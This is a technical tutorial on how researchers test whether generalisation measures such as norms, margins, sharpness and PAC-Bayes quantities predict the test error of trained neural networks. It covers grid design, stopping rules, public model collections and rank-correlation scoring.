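# How to test whether a generalisation measure predicts the test error of trained neural networks

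## What a generalisation measure is and why it is tested on many networks

A generalisation measure is a number computed from a trained neural network, without using any test data, to indicate how much worse the network will do on new examples than on the examples it learned from. Some measures come from mathematical theorems and others from experiments. Researchers usually test a measure by training many networks, computing the measure for each, and checking whether the networks with higher values do worse on new data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks, and *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) applied a stricter test to 24 measures.

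### The basic terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. Suppose a network learns to sort photographs into ten classes from 50,000 training examples. After training, it sorts all 50,000 correctly, so its training error, the share of training examples it gets wrong, is 0%. It gets 1,200 wrong out of 10,000 photographs not used in training, so its test error is 12%. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, which is 12 percentage points here. The gap equals the test error whenever the training error is zero.

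Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers in the network (its depth), the number of units in each layer (its width), how large a step each update takes (the learning rate) and the number of examples used in each update (the batch size). A training setup is one full choice of architecture, dataset and hyperparameters. The seed is the number that fixes the randomness of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training the same setup with another seed gives a different network, perhaps with a different test error, such as 12.4%.

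A generalisation measure may use the weights, the training data or the course of training, but not test data, and it should rise with the gap. If the measure is 50 for the made-up network and 80 for another, the second should have the larger gap. Terms and definitions vary between papers. Jiang and colleagues call a generalisation measure a "complexity measure", Dziugaite and colleagues call the gap "generalization error", and Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, compute the gap from losses rather than error rates.

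Training error alone cannot serve as a generalisation measure. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, were motivated by an experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and others, who trained large networks on photographs with the correct labels and again with random labels. Training error fell to about zero both times. A network that has memorised random labels can only guess on new examples, so two networks of the same size and with the same near-zero training error can have very different gaps between training and test error.

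### The families of measures

The oldest measures count parameters, or use the closely related VC dimension, which is roughly the largest number of examples that networks of a given shape could label in every possible way. Weight norms measure how large the weights are, or how far they have moved from their starting values. One of these, the path norm, multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, adds up the products for all routes, and takes the square root.

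A margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. Large margins should go with small gaps, so the measure is usually one divided by the margin. Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights are slightly changed. PAC-Bayes quantities come from a theory that bounds the average error of networks with randomly perturbed weights. The bound grows with the distance between the distribution of perturbed weights and a distribution fixed before seeing the data. A network that tolerates large perturbations gets a smaller bound, which is why PAC-Bayes and sharpness measures usually appear together. Other measures come from the training run, such as the number of steps needed to reach a certain loss, or how much the updates computed from different batches differ at the end of training.

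### Why guaranteed bounds do not settle the matter

Many of these measures started life as part of a generalisation bound, a theorem that puts a ceiling on the error. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the general form:

P( error on new data ≤ training error + ε(n, δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a small chance of failure that the user picks, and ε is the complexity term, which contains the norm, the parameter count or whatever else the theorem uses. If δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.20 for the made-up network, then its error on new data is at most 20%, with 99% confidence. Its actual error is 12%, so the bound is loose but informative. If ε is 3, the bound is 300%. Error cannot exceed 100%, so this bound holds for every classifier, even one that gets every photograph wrong, and theorists call it vacuous.

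Most bounds are vacuous for networks of realistic size. Dziugaite and Roy explain why this is true of bounds based on parameter counts. A network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters, so the bound drops below 100% only when there are at least as many training examples as parameters. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a first layer of 72 units is already too large. Each unit has 784 inputs, so the layer has some 56,000 weights, about as many as there are training images. Norm-based bounds can be far worse. The table compares two of them with non-vacuous bounds, including a recent one from Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Escaping Parameter Space*. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are standard image networks.

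| Bound | Network and data | Ceiling on error | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based, computed by Bazinet and colleagues | Convolutional network, MNIST | 314,000,000% | 0.50% |
| Norm-based, computed by Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.8 × 10²¹ % | 5.84% |
| PAC-Bayes, Dziugaite and Roy | Networks with random weights, two-class MNIST | 16–22% | about 3% |
| Through a simpler substitute network, Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 17.36% | 5.84% |
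| Through the last hidden layer, Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

A vacuous bound may still rank networks correctly. Suppose a theorem gives 300% for one network and 400% for another. Neither figure is useful as a guarantee, but if the second network has the larger generalisation gap, and the same holds for most of several thousand pairs, the theorem probably captures something about generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues judge bounds by such orderings for this reason. Dropping a constant from the formula or taking its square root also leaves the ordering unchanged. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, treat "bound" and "measure" as the same thing for modern networks, and advise using both to compare networks.

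A measure can also change in the opposite direction to the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues point to published bounds that grow as the training set grows, although the gap shrinks. Parameter count has the same problem, since networks with more parameters tended to have smaller gaps among those Jiang and colleagues studied.

### Three ways to compare measures

Jiang and colleagues consider three ways to compare generalisation measures: checking how tight a bound each one gives, adding each one to the training objective to see whether the networks generalise better, and checking how well each one correlates with the generalisation gap across many trained networks.

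A tight bound is attractive because it comes with a proof. The objection in 2019 was that almost all bounds were vacuous. That objection is now weaker for image networks, as the lower half of the table shows, but the recent bounds became tight through methods close to the old practice of keeping some data back and counting mistakes. Göring and colleagues train five extra networks, each on four fifths of the data. On the remaining fifth, they check how often a vote among the nearest training examples, as the network represents them internally, gives the wrong class. They then add two terms for disagreement between this vote, the partial network and the full one. For their tightest bound, Bazinet and colleagues test a substitute network on training data that it has not seen and add its disagreement with the real network. Dziugaite and colleagues remark that a bound from held-out data is sharp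 but explains very little, because it does not show what would happen if one changed the depth or the learning rate.

Zhang and Louis found a different problem with a tight bound based on compressing the network. The bound is the sum of the compressed network's training error and a complexity term. As they enlarged the training set, the training error rose towards the compressed network's test error, while the complexity term stayed almost flat, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The bound was therefore tight mostly because compression had raised the training error, and the complexity term, which should explain generalisation, contributed very little.

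Adding the measure to the training objective seems closer to a proper experiment, because it tests whether lowering the measure also lowers test error, but Jiang and colleagues raise two problems. The extra term can make training harder, and if training then fails to lower the measure, the experiment doesn't show what effect lowering it would have. Ordinary training also tends to find some of the many networks that fit the data rather than others, and nobody can switch this tendency off. A penalty may therefore bring no improvement because ordinary training was already having the same effect.

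If training to reduce a measure lowers test error, the measure may still fail to predict test error across networks. Cheng and colleagues give the example of weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights that often lowers test error. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten and divide those of the next layer by ten without changing any prediction. This can change the sum of squared weights enormously, so the sum is not a reliable way to compare networks, however useful the penalty is within one training setup. Similarly, training methods that seek low sharpness often improve accuracy. But *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) compared 56 image networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs,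 and found that sharper networks did not have systematically higher test error, and in some comparisons had lower test error.

Probably the best recent use of the training-objective method was to make generalisation worse on purpose. Göring and colleagues added a penalty that pushes apart the internal representations of images from the same class, and trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers. With each of four types of unit, training accuracy stayed near 100% while test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level of pure guessing. This is good evidence that a network can lose its ability to generalise when images from the same class are no longer represented close together. It is weaker evidence for their measure, which is an error rate on held-out images and would be expected to worsen along with test accuracy. It also does not show that this structure explains why ordinary networks,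 trained without the penalty, have different generalisation gaps.

The remaining option is to measure correlation over a collection of trained networks, as Jiang and colleagues did and most later studies do. The results depend on which networks are in the collection. For instance, training some networks on partly random labels can produce a wide range of generalisation gaps, but nobody trains that way in practice, and a measure that detects memorised noise may not help distinguish two normally trained networks.

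### One hyperparameter, two effects

The more serious weakness of correlation is that a single hyperparameter, such as batch size, can change both the measure and the gap. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), an influential early study of sharpness, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six network types with a small batch of 256 examples and with a large batch of a tenth of the training data, five runs each. For a shallow convolutional network on CIFAR-10, average sharpness rose from 28.58 with the small batch to 707.23 with the large batch, and test accuracy fell from 80.04% to 77.26%. For all six types, the large-batch networks were sharper and less accurate on new data.

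Keskar and colleagues concluded that large batches lead to sharp solutions, and that sharp solutions generalise badly. Their results are equally consistent with large batches raising sharpness and separately widening the gap, with sharpness having no influence on the gap. Comparing two batch sizes cannot distinguish these explanations. A fake measure that returns the batch size would also have ordered the networks correctly in all six cases. Similarly, if a study varies only width and wider networks have smaller gaps, any quantity that shrinks with width will look like a good measure.

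Later work suggests that the worry is real. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who also tested fine-tuned image and language networks, found that sharpness followed training settings such as the learning rate more closely than it followed generalisation. A higher learning rate went with lower test error in some setups and higher test error in others, and the apparent link between sharpness and test error changed sign accordingly, which a causal link should not do. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) guards against the same problem by reporting correlations separately for each training recipe. One recipe, mixup, trains a network on blends of two examples, which shifts both the gaps and the values of the measures. Among the mixup networks, sharpness correlated negatively with the gap.

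Varying many hyperparameters together helps, but a measure that tracks only one of them can still score nearly as well as a serious candidate. Jiang and colleagues varied seven, then considered an artificial measure that reflects depth perfectly and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. It scored 0.362 on Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The path norm, which has a theory behind it, scored 0.373 on the same networks.

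### Explaining generalisation and choosing a network

How much the common cause matters depends on what the measure is for. A measure meant to explain generalisation must keep tracking the gap when conditions change. But if someone just wants to choose the best of twenty trained networks to deploy, the measure only has to work on those twenty, even if it works for the wrong reason.

Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the difference with the support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary and picks the smallest weights that keep every example at a set margin. The size of the learned weights gives a bound on the classifier's error, and in suitable conditions the bound is informative. But multiplying all the weights by ten after training changes no prediction, so the size of the weights cannot cause the error. It results from the data and the training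 rule, and it predicts the error well as long as neither changes.

Explaining generalisation and choosing a network call for different tests. To test an explanation, Dziugaite and colleagues compare pairs of networks that share every hyperparameter but one, and they argue that a theory is only as strong as its weakest case. For choosing, the natural test is how good a network the measure selects from a list of candidates, or how closely it predicts each candidate's error. Someone choosing a network also cares about test error itself, so the gap between training and test error can mislead them. A network with 30% training error and 35% test error has a gap of only 5 points, but nobody would prefer it to the made-up network with its gap of 12. Someone choosing a network can also often set aside a few thousand labelled examples and count mistakes, so the measure has to compete with that on accuracy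 or on the resources it needs. A measure that goes wrong only for two-layer networks has failed as a general explanation, but that doesn't matter to someone whose candidates all have fifty layers.

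## Training the networks and computing the measures

Every test of a generalisation measure starts with a collection of trained networks, usually built as a full grid. The researcher picks several hyperparameters and a few values for each, then trains a network for every combination. Two depths, two widths and two learning rates make eight setups. Each setup can later be compared with one that differs only in depth, one that differs only in width and one that differs only in learning rate, which makes the comparisons controlled. However, each additional hyperparameter with three values triples the number of networks to train.

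Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters with three values each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 setups. They trained the full grid five times on CIFAR-10 and also trained it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, for a total of more than 10,000 networks. Dziugaite and colleagues varied five settings, two of which concern the data, giving 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 1,000 setups with ten seeds each. Both groups used variants of Network-in-Network, an architecture of stacked blocks, each with three convolutional layers that slide small filters across the image.

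| | Jiang and colleagues | Dziugaite and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setups | 2,187 | 1,000 |
| Networks per setup | 5 on CIFAR-10, plus a run on SVHN | 10 |
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, with SVHN as a separate check | CIFAR-10 or SVHN, as one of the varied settings |
| Training images | Not varied | 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000 |
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks | 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 blocks |
| Width (channels per layer) | 192, 384 or 768 | 200, 250, 300, 350 or 400 |
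| Learning rate | 3 values, different for each optimiser | 5 values from 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Optimiser | Momentum SGD, Adam or RMSProp | Momentum SGD |
| Batch size | 32, 64 or 128 | Not varied |
| Dropout | 0, 0.25 or 0.5 | None |
| Weight decay | Zero or one of two positive values | None |
| End of training | Cross-entropy of 0.01, estimated on 100 batches | Cross-entropy of 0.01 on the whole training set |
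| Discarded runs | Under 5% | About 300 of 10,000 |
| Measures | More than 40 | 24 |

Jiang and colleagues repeated the grid to check that their scores were stable. Dziugaite and colleagues made the seeds part of the comparison. Training ten networks with different seeds in each of two setups gives 100 pairs, and a measure can be scored by how often it orders the two setups correctly across these pairs, when only the seeds change.

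### Which settings to vary, and how far

A hyperparameter is worth varying if it changes the gap by more than chance does and if the networks still train at every value. Jiang and colleagues looked at the first condition using rules of thumb, for example that networks with more layers, smaller batches or more dropout (switching off a random share of units at each training step) have smaller gaps. They compared each rule with the actual gaps among networks that differed only in that hyperparameter. Kendall's τ was 0.97 for dropout, 0.91 for depth, 0.74 for weight decay, 0.73 for learning rate and 0.65 for batch size, but only 0.17 for width and −0.06 for the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates).

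Width was also a problem for Dziugaite and colleagues, whose widest networks had only twice as many channels as the narrowest. All their networks had far more parameters than they needed, so the generalisation gap hardly changed with width, and only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons could be distinguished from noise. An experiment can't show whether a measure predicts the effect of width if width has almost no effect. It is probably worth training networks at the two extreme values of each hyperparameter, with a few seeds, before training the whole grid.

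It is also hard to change one hyperparameter alone. Jiang and colleagues tuned the learning rates to each optimiser, using 0.1, 0.032 and 0.01 for momentum SGD but 0.001, 0.00032 and 0.0001 for Adam and RMSProp, which adapt the step size to each weight. Two networks that differ only in optimiser according to the grid can therefore have learning rates 100 times apart. Changing the batch size also changes how many times a network sees each image before the learning rate drops. Their schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth after 60,000 updates and again after 90,000. With 50,000 training images, a network still in training at the first cut has seen each image about 38 times at a batch size of 32, but about 154 times at 128. Dziugaite and colleagues avoided both problems by using one optimiser and a constant learning rate, so their experiments don't show how measures respond to a change of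 optimiser.

The differences in the gap should come from choices that people actually make. Training on partly random labels spreads the gaps out artificially and can greatly raise a measure's score. Suppose a collection has 300 networks: 100 trained on correct labels, 100 with a quarter of the labels replaced by random ones, and 100 with half replaced. The gaps might cluster around 12, 35 and 55 points. A measure that detects only how much noise a network has memorised would order all 30,000 pairs from different groups correctly and the 14,850 pairs within groups at random, so its τ would be 30,000 ÷ 44,850, or about 0.67. None of the real measures that Jiang and colleagues tested scored that high on their normally trained networks.

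### When to stop training

The simplest stopping rule is to train for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Jiang and colleagues found that this can completely change the conclusions. Networks that train faster fit the training data more closely by the end, and the training loss alone can then predict the gap very well.

Suppose two networks both have a test error of 15%, but the faster one has reached a training error of 0% while the slower one still gets 6% of the training examples wrong. The gaps between their test and training errors are 15 and 9 points. The training loss ranks these gaps correctly, although the networks are equally good on new images. Any measure that depends on how closely a network fits its training data, such as the margin, would misleadingly appear predictive for the same reason.

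Both studies therefore trained each network until its cross-entropy reached 0.01. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the examples. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the correct class. Such networks classify nearly all the training images correctly, so the gap is almost the same as the test error, and differences in training error can no longer explain differences in the gap.

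One could also stop training at a fixed training error. Jiang and colleagues observed that networks with the same cross-entropy usually have very similar training errors, so the choice matters little for the results. They preferred cross-entropy because training error fluctuates more. Cross-entropy also remains informative after training error reaches zero, because it continues to fall.

The rule is inexact in practice if the loss is only estimated. Jiang and colleagues estimated it from 100 random batches, because repeatedly computing it on the whole training set takes a lot of computation. If these batches were the same size as the training batches, the estimate used 3,200 images at a batch size of 32 and 12,800 at a batch size of 128, so it was noisier for small batches. The final losses spread out around 0.01 with a long tail, and even these differences helped predict the gap. The final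 cross-entropy scored 0.147 on Ψ, which is Kendall's τ within groups of networks that differ in one hyperparameter, averaged over the groups and hyperparameters. The sum of squared weights, a measure suggested by some theories, scored 0.052. Dziugaite and colleagues computed the loss on the full training set instead, which is safer. Anyone who relies on an estimate should at least include the final training loss as a baseline that any serious measure should beat.

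The loss threshold at which training stops also affects the scores. Jiang and colleagues also scored their measures on networks that had stopped at a loss of 0.1. One of the sharpness measures, based on the largest worst-case weight change a network can absorb, had a Ψ of 0.406 at the stricter threshold and 0.191 at the looser one. Scores from studies with different thresholds are therefore hard to compare, even when everything else matches.

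### What the stopping rule costs

Training every network to a fixed loss limits the kinds of network that can be included. The most important exclusion is data augmentation, in which the network trains on randomly altered copies of the training images, such as shifted or mirrored ones. Jiang and colleagues found that networks trained this way often could not reach a loss of 0.01. Mixing networks trained with and without augmentation would also bring back the original problem. Augmented networks consistently generalise better, so a measure that reflects the training loss could rank networks well just by revealing which ones had augmentation. Both studies left augmentation out, but image classifiers in practical use nearly always have it, so the tests apply to networks that few people would deploy.

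Dziugaite and colleagues also left out skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The most successful architectures use them, but it is unclear whether many of the bounds apply to such networks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are small and do not reflect the models companies use in production.

Some runs never reach the threshold. Jiang and colleagues discarded fewer than 5% of their networks, and Dziugaite and colleagues about 3%, including runs with a training accuracy of 99% or less. These losses are small, but they are unlikely to be spread randomly across the grid. A network is more likely to miss the threshold when several settings make training difficult at once, such as strong dropout with a low learning rate, so the measures probably get less testing in those parts of the grid. A published study should state how many runs it lost and which settings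 they used.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three image architectures on CIFAR-10 to predict the gap on corrupted images. One of the three was ResNetV2-32, which has skip connections. They trained every network for 100 epochs, whatever its loss. For the part of the study in which a measure has to choose one network from a set, they then kept only the runs with a cross-entropy of 0.01 or less. Filtering by loss after training is simpler to run.

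However, the filter only sets a ceiling on the training loss. One run may end at 0.009 and another at 0.0001, so the loss can still predict the gap. It seems to have done so here, since choosing the run with the lowest training loss gave a gap about 20% of the way from the best available to the worst, compared with 39% for a random choice. Nakai and colleagues also did not fix the threshold in advance, and they point out that it narrows the range of cross-entropy, which was one of the measures under test. They repeated the analysis at 0.005 and 0.02 and with no threshold. Several findings held at all the finite thresholds, but some comparisons between groups of measures changed without a threshold.

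Stopping training at a fixed loss suits a study meant to explain generalisation, because it removes the most obvious rival explanation, differences in training loss. Training for a fixed number of epochs is closer to how people train networks when they have to choose between them. The training loss must then be one of the baselines, and the threshold for any filter should be set before anyone looks at the results.

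### Using networks that others have trained

Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, and several groups have published the networks they trained. The oldest collection in common use is DEMOGEN, short for Deep Model Generalization, which was released with a 2018 paper on margins by Yiding Jiang and others. It contains 756 networks, some trained on CIFAR-10 and others on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. According to the guide to its code, *DEep MOdel GENeralization dataset (DEMOGEN)*, the networks are variants of Network-in-Network and ResNet-32 that differ in settings practitioners commonly change, such as the strength of dropout and weight decay.

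The networks in DEMOGEN fit their training data to different degrees, which the stopping rule was meant to prevent. Google Research's *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks*, the announcement of the set, gives test accuracies from 60% to 90.5% for the simpler networks trained on CIFAR-10, and gaps from 1% to 35%. A network with a one-point gap therefore has a training accuracy of at most 91.5%, while one with a 35-point gap has a training accuracy of at least 95%. Jiang and colleagues, including all four who wrote the 2018 paper, later criticised the set for this reason and because the depth never varies. It is still useful for trying out code, but a measure that does well on it should also predict better than the training loss does.

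Another set of networks comes from a contest at the 2020 NeurIPS machine learning conference. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan. The organisers include members of both the 2019 and the 2020 studies. Entrants submitted a Python function that takes a trained network and its training data and returns a number. The networks were divided into several tasks, each with its own type of model and image dataset. Entrants could download the first group of networks, but the organisers scored the functions on two further groups, one during development and the other in the final phase from 22 October to 1 November. They kept both of these groups private, which made it difficult to tune a measure to them.

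The contest page, CodaLab's *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), was still online in January 2026, but it listed the public data as a download of 0 MB. The organisers released the trained models and their statistics in a separate code repository, also called *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. Because everything is now public, a measure can be tuned to the contest's tasks. Anyone who develops a measure on this set should hold out some of the tasks until the measure is final.

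Later collections are larger and serve more purposes. *Model Zoos* (2022) published about 50,000 networks, mainly for research on what can be learned from the weights of a whole population of networks, including how to generate new weights. The files are on Zenodo, a public research archive, where they should stay available for at least 20 years, and the code for recreating and extending the set is public. The collection was not built around a common training loss, so the same check against the training loss applies. Dziugaite and colleagues have released their code and data, which are the easiest starting point for rescoring their 24 measures in a different way.

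Ready-made networks are also limited because some measures need information that is lost when training ends. Computing how far the weights have moved requires the starting weights. Jiang and colleagues also counted the updates needed to bring the loss down to 0.1 and then from 0.1 to 0.01, and measured how much the gradients varied after the first epoch. Anyone who trains a new collection should save all of this during training. If the starting weights are missing, the code that Nakai and colleagues describe for one sharpness measure uses the distance from zero instead, which is a different measure under the same name. It also helps to hold back some of the training images, as Nakai and colleagues did with a fifth of theirs, to compare the measures with ordinary validation accuracy.

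### Merging batch normalisation into the weights

Most of these networks contain batch normalisation, which has to be removed before anyone computes a measure from the weights. For each output channel of the preceding layer, a batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Jiang and colleagues used it because their networks did not reliably reach a low loss without it.

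Normalisation makes the size of the weights arbitrary. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten also multiplies the mean and standard deviation of its output by ten, and the normalisation cancels the change. The network makes the same predictions, but its sum of squared weights is far larger and its apparent sharpness is different.

After training, the mean and standard deviation are fixed numbers, so the two layers together do nothing that a single layer could not do. Suppose a weight is 0.5, the stored mean is 1, the standard deviation is 4, the learned factor is 2 and the learned constant is 0.3. For an input x the result is

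2 × (0.5x − 1) ÷ 4 + 0.3 = 0.25x − 0.2

so one can replace the pair of layers with a single layer whose weight is 0.25 and whose constant is −0.2. Both studies did this for every network before computing any measure. It removes the arbitrary scale within a layer, although in networks with ReLU units one can still shift weight size from one layer to the next without changing any prediction.

### Searching for the largest harmless perturbation

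Sharpness measures describe how sensitive a network's performance is to changes in its weights. One way to compute them is to fix the size of the change and record how much the loss rises. Jiang and colleagues instead searched for the size of change that raises the training error to about 10%. The larger that change, the flatter the network, and the smaller, the sharper.

In the random form of the search, the change is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every weight independently. The search works by repeated halving:

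1. Choose a lower and an upper limit for σ, and try the value halfway between them.
2. Add noise of that size to the trained weights and estimate the training accuracy on a number of random batches.
3. Do this several times with fresh noise, starting from the original weights each time, and average the accuracies.
4. If accuracy has dropped by more than 10 points, make the current σ the new upper limit. Otherwise make it the new lower limit.
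5. Try the new halfway value, and stop when the drop is close enough to 10 points or the two limits have almost met.

Suppose the limits are 0 and 0.2 for a made-up network that makes no training errors. At σ = 0.1 the training error is 45%, so 0.1 becomes the upper limit. The error is then 4% at 0.05, 13% at 0.075, 8% at 0.0625 and 10% at about 0.069, where the search ends. The measure is 1/σ², which is about 210 here. A second network that reaches 10% error at σ = 0.03 has a measure of about 1,100, so it should have the larger gap. The method assumes that more noise always means more error, which Jiang and colleagues say is true of almost all their networks.

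The search also supplies the missing quantity in a PAC-Bayes measure, whose formula is

‖w − w⁰‖² ÷ (4σ²) + log(m/δ) + 10

Here w stands for the trained weights, w⁰ for the starting weights, m for the number of training examples and δ for the chance of failure, which is 0.01. The first term is large for networks that moved far from their starting point or are sensitive to noise. The 10 is added because the theorem requires σ to be fixed before seeing the data, but the search picks it from up to 20,000 values, and the natural logarithm of 20,000 is about 9.9. A second version of the measure replaces w⁰ with zero, so the first term uses the size of the weights instead of the distance they moved.

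The worst-case form uses the most damaging change to the weights instead of an average one. The aim is to find the largest α for which training error stays at or below 10% after any change that moves no weight by more than α. For each candidate α, the search starts from a small random change, because the gradient of a fully trained network is close to zero and progress from the original weights would be extremely slow. It then takes steps that increase the cross-entropy, since training error has no useful gradient, and pulls the change back whenever a step leaves the permitted range. It repeats this from several random starts, keeps the lowest accuracy it finds, and halves the interval as before. If the search misses the worst change, the network appears flatter than it is, and this measurement error may be larger for some architectures than for others.

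Both forms treat all weights alike, so they affect small weights more. A change of 0.05 hardly affects a weight of 2, but it can reverse the sign of a weight of 0.01. The magnitude-scaled form therefore makes the change proportional to the weight. In the random version, each weight w receives noise with variance σ′²w² + ε², where ε = 0.001 keeps the variance above zero when w is zero. In the worst-case version, each weight may move by at most α′|w| + ε. With α′ = 0.1, a weight of 2 can move by about 0.2 and a weight of 0.01 by about 0.002, so neither changes sign. The measure 1/α′² had the highest Ψ of all the candidates in the 2019 study.

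The published pseudocode for this search appears to contain errors. As printed, the random search stops when the drop in accuracy is smaller than a tolerance, so it could return the first σ that barely reduces accuracy. The stopping test should compare the drop with the 10-point target. The worst-case listing enforces the limit by shrinking the weights themselves, when it should shrink only the change to them.

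Nakai and colleagues mostly used the other approach, which fixes the size of the change. Their basic sharpness measure takes a single step of fixed length for each batch, in the direction that raises the loss, and averages the rise over the batches. This takes much less computation than a search, but the result depends on the chosen length. Their adaptive version tries a range of lengths and takes the largest rise relative to the length. A result reported for "sharpness" may refer to any of these quantities, and they may rank the networks differently.

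### Margins, path norms and training-set size

A network has one margin per training example, so the study must reduce 50,000 margins to one number. Theorems often use the smallest, but that depends on a single image, which could be blurred or mislabelled. Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues both use the 10th percentile instead, the value that 10% of the margins fall below. The measure is one divided by this margin or by its square. This works only if the 10th percentile is positive, so the network must classify at least about 90% of the training images correctly. If the margin drops from just above zero to just below it, its inverse jumps from a large positive number to a large negative one. The loss threshold protects against this, but a collection trained for a fixed number of epochs needs a separate check.

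The path norm can be computed without listing every route from input to output, of which a deep network has far too many. One squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs and takes the square root. Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units with incoming weights 1 and 2, and one output that receives them with weights 3 and 1. The products of the weights along the two routes are 3 and 2, and their squares add up to 13. With squared weights, the network computes 1 × 9 + 4 × 1, which is also 13, so the path norm is about 3.6. For their convolutional networks, Nakai and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, the sum of the logarithms of the layers' weight norms, which ignores how the weights connect. Two studies that disagree about the path norm may therefore have computed different measures.

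The calculation should also include the number of training examples if it varies between networks. Most bounds have the form √(C/m), where C is the complexity term and m is the number of examples. Jiang and colleagues compared networks with the same m, so leaving it out did not change the rankings. Dziugaite and colleagues varied m, so they divided every measure by it before taking the root. For example, if C is 100 for a network trained on 6,250 images and 300 for one trained on 50,000, comparing C alone makes the second network seem worse. Dividing by m and taking the root gives 0.126 and 0.077, so the second network correctly seems better.

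Some of a measure's success at predicting the effect of training-set size can come from the division by m. For example, the parameter count stays the same when only the training set changes, so after division by m it always predicts that more data means a smaller gap, although it contains no information about the data. A good score on changes in training-set size is therefore weak evidence for a measure, but a bad score is more informative because it means that C grew faster than the number of examples. Dziugaite and colleagues found such growth for some norm-based bounds, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.

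### Deciding which direction counts as good

By convention, a generalisation measure should rise with the gap, so a quantity expected to fall as the gap grows has to be inverted or have its sign changed. That is why the sharpness measure is 1/σ² and not σ. The sign is easy to get wrong. In the tables published by Jiang and colleagues, the inverse margin has a Ψ of 0.121 in the main comparison of simple baselines but −0.121 in the appendix's full list of results, where the sign is also reversed for each of the seven hyperparameters.

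The positive figure, 0.121, is probably right, because Jiang and colleagues conclude in the text that larger margins go with better generalisation. The inverse margin should also behave much like the negative entropy, which is high when a network puts nearly all its probability on one class, and in the main comparison their scores have the same sign for every hyperparameter. The appendix row labelled as the inverse margin probably contains the margin itself. A reader who used only the appendix would conclude that smaller margins go with better generalisation. The rule of thumb for batch size has a similar reversal, scoring 0.652 in one table and −0.652 in the other. Two checks help guard against such errors. The first is to run the gap itself through the scoring code as if it were a measure, which should return exactly 1 if no two gaps are equal. The second is to confirm by hand that the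 network with the larger margin receives the smaller inverse margin.

Even without such slips, two careful studies can disagree about the direction. Jiang and colleagues expect networks with lower negative entropy, which are less confident, to have smaller gaps. Nakai and colleagues, who were predicting the gap on corrupted images, choose the network with the highest negative entropy, which is the most confident one. Each choice may suit its own setting. Nakai and colleagues fixed the direction of every measure before they looked at the corrupted images, so their scores don't benefit from choosing the sign afterwards.

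A researcher who decides after seeing the results whether a high or a low value is good can make a useless measure that happens to score −0.2 look promising by reporting it as 0.2, and a study of 40 measures offers 40 chances to do this. For some quantities there is no agreed direction. Theory suggests that faster training should go with smaller generalisation gaps, but some experiments have found that optimisers which train faster generalise worse. Jiang and colleagues therefore treated a correlation of either sign as potentially informative for training speed, and found that networks which took longer to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller gaps. This is reasonable in a first exploration, but the direction it suggests then needs to be tested on networks that were not used to choose it.

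## Scoring agreement by ranking

After training, each network has a generalisation gap and a value for each measure. To score how well a measure agrees with the gap, most studies rank the networks by each of the two and count how many pairs of networks are in the same order in both rankings.

### Why studies compare order

The measures have no common scale. The made-up network in the previous section had a sharpness measure of about 210, while one norm-based bound for ResNet-18 has 22 digits, and neither number is meant to equal a gap of 12 points. Ranking avoids this problem because any increasing transformation of a measure leaves the order of the networks unchanged.

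Pearson correlation tests how close the points lie to a straight line, so it can change when a measure is replaced by its logarithm. Suppose three networks have gaps of 10, 12 and 14 points and a measure of 1, 10 and 100. The Pearson correlation is 0.90 for these values and exactly 1 for their logarithms, although the order of the networks is the same. *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026), a study of graph neural networks, which process data made of linked items, compared eight diagnostics by their correlation with test accuracy. The best diagnostic beat the second best by 0.034 on Pearson correlation (using logarithms) and by 0.081 on a rank correlation, and the order of the diagnostics below the top two also differed.

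Ranking also ignores the size of the gaps. Putting two networks in the wrong order lowers a measure's score by the same amount whether their gaps are 20 and 9 points or 10 and 9.9 points, though another seed might have reversed the order of the second pair. A measure could rank every network correctly and still not show whether a gap is 5 points or 15.

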